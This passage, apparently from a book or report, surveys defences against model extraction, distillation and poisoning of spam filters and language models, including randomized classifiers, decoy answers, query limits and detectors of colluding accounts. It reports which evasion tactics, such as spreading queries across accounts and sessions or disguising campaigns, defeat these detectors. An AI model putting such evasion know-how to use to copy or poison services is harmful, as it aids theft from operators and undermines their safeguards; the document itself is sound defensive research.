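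The 2016 study that copied models from prediction services also tested rounding the returned probabilities, on models with several classes. Rounding to four or five decimals made no difference, and rounding to two or three made the copies worse, though still far better than copies made from labels alone. For two-class models, returning only labels raised the average number of queries needed from 41 to about 2,050. Many attackers can still make that many queries, but honest customers lose the probabilities, which they may use to decide which transactions to check by hand.

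Hiding scores also does nothing against distillation, which needs only text. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of copying a language model, none of which used scores.

### Random decisions

A mail filter can choose at random between two classifiers for each message. Vorobeychik and Li (2014) worked out when this helps in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*. They treated reverse engineering as a learning problem, in which the attacker trains a model on inputs and the classifier's decisions about them. They proved that if the operator could learn the classifier efficiently from data, the attacker can efficiently learn a copy that is as close as desired. The attacker's job is easier in one respect, because the attacker's examples fit a classifier of the chosen type exactly, while real mail may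 not.

The proof measures the copy's accuracy on inputs like the examples. A copy that classifies 99.9% of ordinary mail correctly could still misclassify the unusual message a spammer wants to send.

Now suppose that the operator uses classifier 1 with probability $p$ and classifier 2 otherwise, and that the two disagree on a share $\Delta$ of messages. An attacker who fits a single classifier to the decisions does best to copy whichever one the operator uses more, and will mispredict a share

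$$\Delta \times \min(p,\,1-p)$$

of them. If the classifiers disagree on 10% of messages, an equal mixture makes the copy wrong 5% of the time. But if classifier 1 misjudges 8% of messages and classifier 2 only 4%, the mixture misjudges 6%, so honest users pay for the attacker's confusion.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on the attack. In a *targeted* attack, the attacker crafts one message to get past one classifier. In Vorobeychik and Li's model, the message always gets through if the operator uses that classifier, and gets through with probability $1-\Delta$ if the operator uses the other. An equal mixture therefore cuts the attacker's success from 100% to $1-\Delta/2$, or 95% in the example. No other mixture does better, however accurate the classifiers are. Taken literally, this means pairing the two most dissimilar classifiers available, even bad ones, which Vorobeychik and Li call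 unreasonable in practice. Mixing good classifiers helps little, because two that each misjudge 1% of messages can disagree on at most 2%, which cuts the attacker's success to 99% at best.

*Indiscriminate* attacks, such as most spam, affect a broad range of messages. Against them, the operator should usually use only the more accurate classifier, unless it is also easier to attack. In that case, mixing can draw the attacker towards the other classifier. Vorobeychik and Li expect such differences to be negligible in practice, but even a small difference can make mixing worthwhile. With the error rates above, if attacking classifier 1 would spoil 50% of decisions, mixing is better under their formula once attacking classifier 2 would spoil just over 51%. The benefit disappears if the attacker picks the more damaging target instead of the one that best fits the observed decisions.

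In experiments on Enron emails, mixing two classifiers that looked at different features made the attacker's copy less accurate. The advantage faded as the operator trained on more mail, because the classifiers became more alike.

The model also does not account for repeated attempts. A spammer whose message fails can send it again, and in the example a single retry raises the chance of success from 95% to 97.5%. An outsider who repeats a query can also see the label change, which reveals that the classifiers disagree about that message.

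### Misleading the attacker

In 2006 Barreno and colleagues proposed giving attackers false evidence about the learner's state. The learner might alter the data an attacker sees so that the attacker misjudges the boundary between accepted and rejected inputs. It might also appear not to have been trained on a particular intrusion. Attackers who believed this would start using that intrusion, and the sudden increase would give them away. Barreno and colleagues called these defences speculative and left future research to find out whether they work.

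*Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) tests a related idea on language models. Some copying programs choose their next question from the names in the last answer. When the length, wording and number of questions in a session look suspicious, the defence adds a sentence mentioning an obsolete topic to its answer, such as the theory that illness comes from an imbalance of bodily fluids. Each of 1,500 such topics leads to three more, so the program uses up its queries collecting accurate but useless information.

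After 500 queries, a copy of GPT-4.1 agreed with the original on 54.1% of medical exam questions with the defence in place and 62.3% without it. Across five tests in medicine, finance and law, the defence reduced agreement by an average of 6.2 percentage points. It had almost no effect on programs that ignored the answers when choosing questions. Spreading the queries across 20 separate sessions also weakened the defence, cutting the reduction on the medical questions from 8.2 points to 1.1.

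Dai and Dong report that their defence does not reduce accuracy for legitimate users, while adding noise to a service's outputs reduces it by 2.1% and adding a watermark reduces it by 4.8%. Their defence flagged none of 8,242 legitimate questions, but these were benchmark questions tested one at a time, and part of the suspicion score builds up over a session. In a separate check on heavy legitimate users, 95% of scores were at most 0.57, just under the threshold of 0.6, so some of the other 5% may have crossed it.

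All the added facts are true, so this experiment shows that a service can make an attacker waste queries, but not that a filter's answers can mislead an attacker about its boundary. Misleading answers would have to include some wrong decisions or scores, which honest senders might receive too.

Other defences rewrite a language model's answers to make them poorer training material. Liu and colleagues tried three of these against three copying methods. SeqKD trains the copy on answers to a fixed list of prompts, QEDKS generates its own follow-up questions, and SODA teaches the copy to prefer the original's answers to its own. The table shows the copy's accuracy in per cent:

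| Copying method | Original answers | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.6 | 56.8 | 56.6 | 57.3 |
| QEDKS | 63.3 | 59.8 | 63.8 | 62.6 |
| SODA | 57.7 | 58.3 | 57.5 | 57.1 |

Only one of the nine combinations changed the copy's accuracy by much more than a point, and two made the copy slightly better. Liu and colleagues did not measure how useful the rewritten answers would be to ordinary customers. Attackers may also notice the rewriting. In their advisory on Chinese AI companies, the NSA, CISA and FBI allege that the companies try to detect countermeasures by checking the quality of the answers they collect.

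### Limits on queries

A query limit works only if the attacker needs more queries than it allows and can't open more accounts. Under a limit of 100 queries a day per account, Lowd and Meek's quickest search for good words would take a month with one account but a day with 30. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports campaigns that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, an average of under 700 per account.

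The number of queries needed to copy an ability depends on what the copy can already do. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, trained small models on answers to maths problems. A model that already had the skill gained 9.8 points on a test of school maths from 100 prompts, and using 900 prompts did not increase the gain. A model that lacked the skill gained 7.5 points from 1,000 prompts, 10.4 from 3,000 and 15.9 from 10,000. A query limit could slow the second model, but one low enough to stop the first would shut out ordinary customers.

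### Detecting suspicious queries

Operators can also look for patterns in the queries. Barreno and colleagues suggested watching for a sudden cluster of inputs near the decision boundary, a sign that someone may be mapping it. Liu and colleagues tested three detectors designed to catch model copying, each applied to batches of 50 queries. MMD compares a batch with ordinary traffic, PRADA checks whether the distances between queries look natural, and SEAT counts the pairs of queries that are unusually similar.

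| Detector | SeqKD batches flagged | QEDKS batches flagged | Ordinary batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 25% |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0% |

QEDKS builds its questions from templates and follow-ups, which makes them stand out. SeqKD took its prompts from a pool in which 80% came from real users, so there was little to detect. The false-alarm figures are of little use because they are based on only four ordinary batches. PRADA's 25% means it flagged one of the four, and a detector that flagged none could still have an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 50%.

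Detectors that study one account at a time can also miss an attacker who uses many. The US agencies say that the Chinese companies also spread their requests over several providers, so no single provider sees the whole campaign. *FlowGuard* (2026), a defence for intrusion detectors in energy systems, checks only the content of each query, so the number of accounts doesn't matter. But it can't detect a campaign whose individual queries all look ordinary.

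Khilar instead looked for groups of accounts whose questions shift together. The data were real conversations with ChatGPT, in which Khilar replaced 50 accounts with colluding ones that each sent a typical number of queries. After settling the design on earlier data, Khilar ran it once on 17 later weeks. The most robust detector gave these results:

| Group added to the traffic | Weeks in which the detector caught or flagged it |
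|---|---|
| 50 accounts openly copying maths ability | 100% |
| 50 accounts, partly disguised | 57% |
| 50 accounts, designed to be least detectable | 4% |
| 10 honest accounts running a maths benchmark | 100% |
| 3 honest accounts running a maths benchmark | 34% |

With no group added, it raised an alarm 1.9% of the time. In the earlier data, detectors that checked each account separately caught the open campaign in at most 1% of weeks.

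The honest benchmark teams set off the alarm because the detector responds to coordinated changes of topic, whatever the reason. Ordinary people coordinate too, as when a homework deadline sends hundreds of students to the same problems. A campaign is detectable only if it stands out more than the most distinctive innocent group that week. Khilar gives a worst-case bound. If an innocent group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a share $\pi$ of weeks, a detector with false-alarm rate $\alpha$ can catch the campaign at most $\alpha/\pi$ of the time. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and such a group in one week out of five, the detector can catch the campaign at most 5% of the time.

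Resellers that pass on real customers' requests may come close to this worst case. Khilar cites a campaign, reported by Anthropic, that forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days, or about six per account per day. Nobody has tested the detector on such traffic.

The colluders in Khilar's test were also unrealistically common, at 14 to 50% of the accounts. When they made up 2.5% or less, no detector both caught them reliably and kept false alarms low. When attackers are rare, even a good detector of individual accounts can flag mostly innocent customers. If 50 of 100,000 accounts are colluding, a detector that flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else will flag 45 colluders and about 1,000 innocent customers.

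Detection can still be useful if evading it reduces how much outsiders learn. The best campaign that escaped every detector improved the copy by 4.4 points, compared with 10.4 for a campaign that made the same number of queries without trying to hide. This evidence is encouraging but thin, since it comes from one small model and 4.4 points is only about 18 problems out of 400.

An operator can also experiment on suspected accounts. Khilar simulated slowing down a flagged group at random times to see whether its work moved to other accounts. The test caught every campaign that moved its work, but it also flagged honest teams with backup accounts 82 to 98% of the time. The test would take 12 weeks and slow down any legitimate customers in the group.

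### Should the design be secret?

Operators often hide how a system works as well as what it has learned. The argument against hiding the design starts from Kerckhoffs' principle that security should not depend on a secret design. Designs leak through shipped copies, as Cylance found, leaving an operator who relied on secrecy with no protection. Secrecy also obstructs people with good reasons to examine the system. Because of it, auditors could not determine why Gmail treated the two parties' mail differently, and a sender whose mail has disappeared will find it hard to challenge the decision.

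Defenders of secrecy reply that a learned filter has nothing like a cryptographic key. The owner of a leaked key can quickly generate a new one, and the old key reveals nothing about the new one. A filter's state, however, has to reflect what spam and legitimate mail look like. Replacing it takes fresh data and training, and the new state will resemble the old one because the mail has not changed much. Spammers can use anything the operator discloses to adapt.

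But this difference also weakens the case for secrecy, because the state reflects the outside world and someone with similar mail can reconstruct part of it without any leak. For this reason, Barreno and colleagues doubted that hiding the training data, and therefore the state, would help much. They thought hiding which features a system uses might be realistic, but only for systems with few deployments.

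A possible compromise is to publish the update rule and protect the state, as SpamBayes and POPFile did. Evaders would still have most of their work to do. Graham-Cumming, who wrote POPFile, still needed 10,000 messages to beat one user's copy.

Poisoners would gain more, because the rule would tell them which messages enter training. But some rules make poisoning expensive even for an attacker who knows them. Barreno and colleagues analysed a simple detector that accepts anything within a fixed distance of the average of its training data, and retrains on whatever it accepts. The attacker knows everything about it and tries to drag the average towards a forbidden point. If the detector starts with $N$ training examples, moving the average by $D$ times the fixed distance takes at least

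$$N\,(e^{D}-1)$$

hostile examples. With 1,000 initial examples, this is about 1,700 for $D = 1$ and 19,000 for $D = 3$. Few real filters are simple enough for such a calculation, but where it is possible, the operator can check before publishing whether the rule would survive disclosure.

The compromise helps auditors and wronged users less. From a published rule, an auditor could learn that some people's complaints affect what others receive, but not whether complaints explain a particular gap between senders. That requires seeing the state, which an operator could show the auditor in confidence. A sender whose mail disappears needs to know what the filter has recorded about them, such as a blocklist entry or a complaint rate. An operator could disclose this to each sender without publishing the rest of the state. Spammers could also request their own records and would learn when a domain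 had become useless, but not which words the filter treats as signs of legitimate mail.
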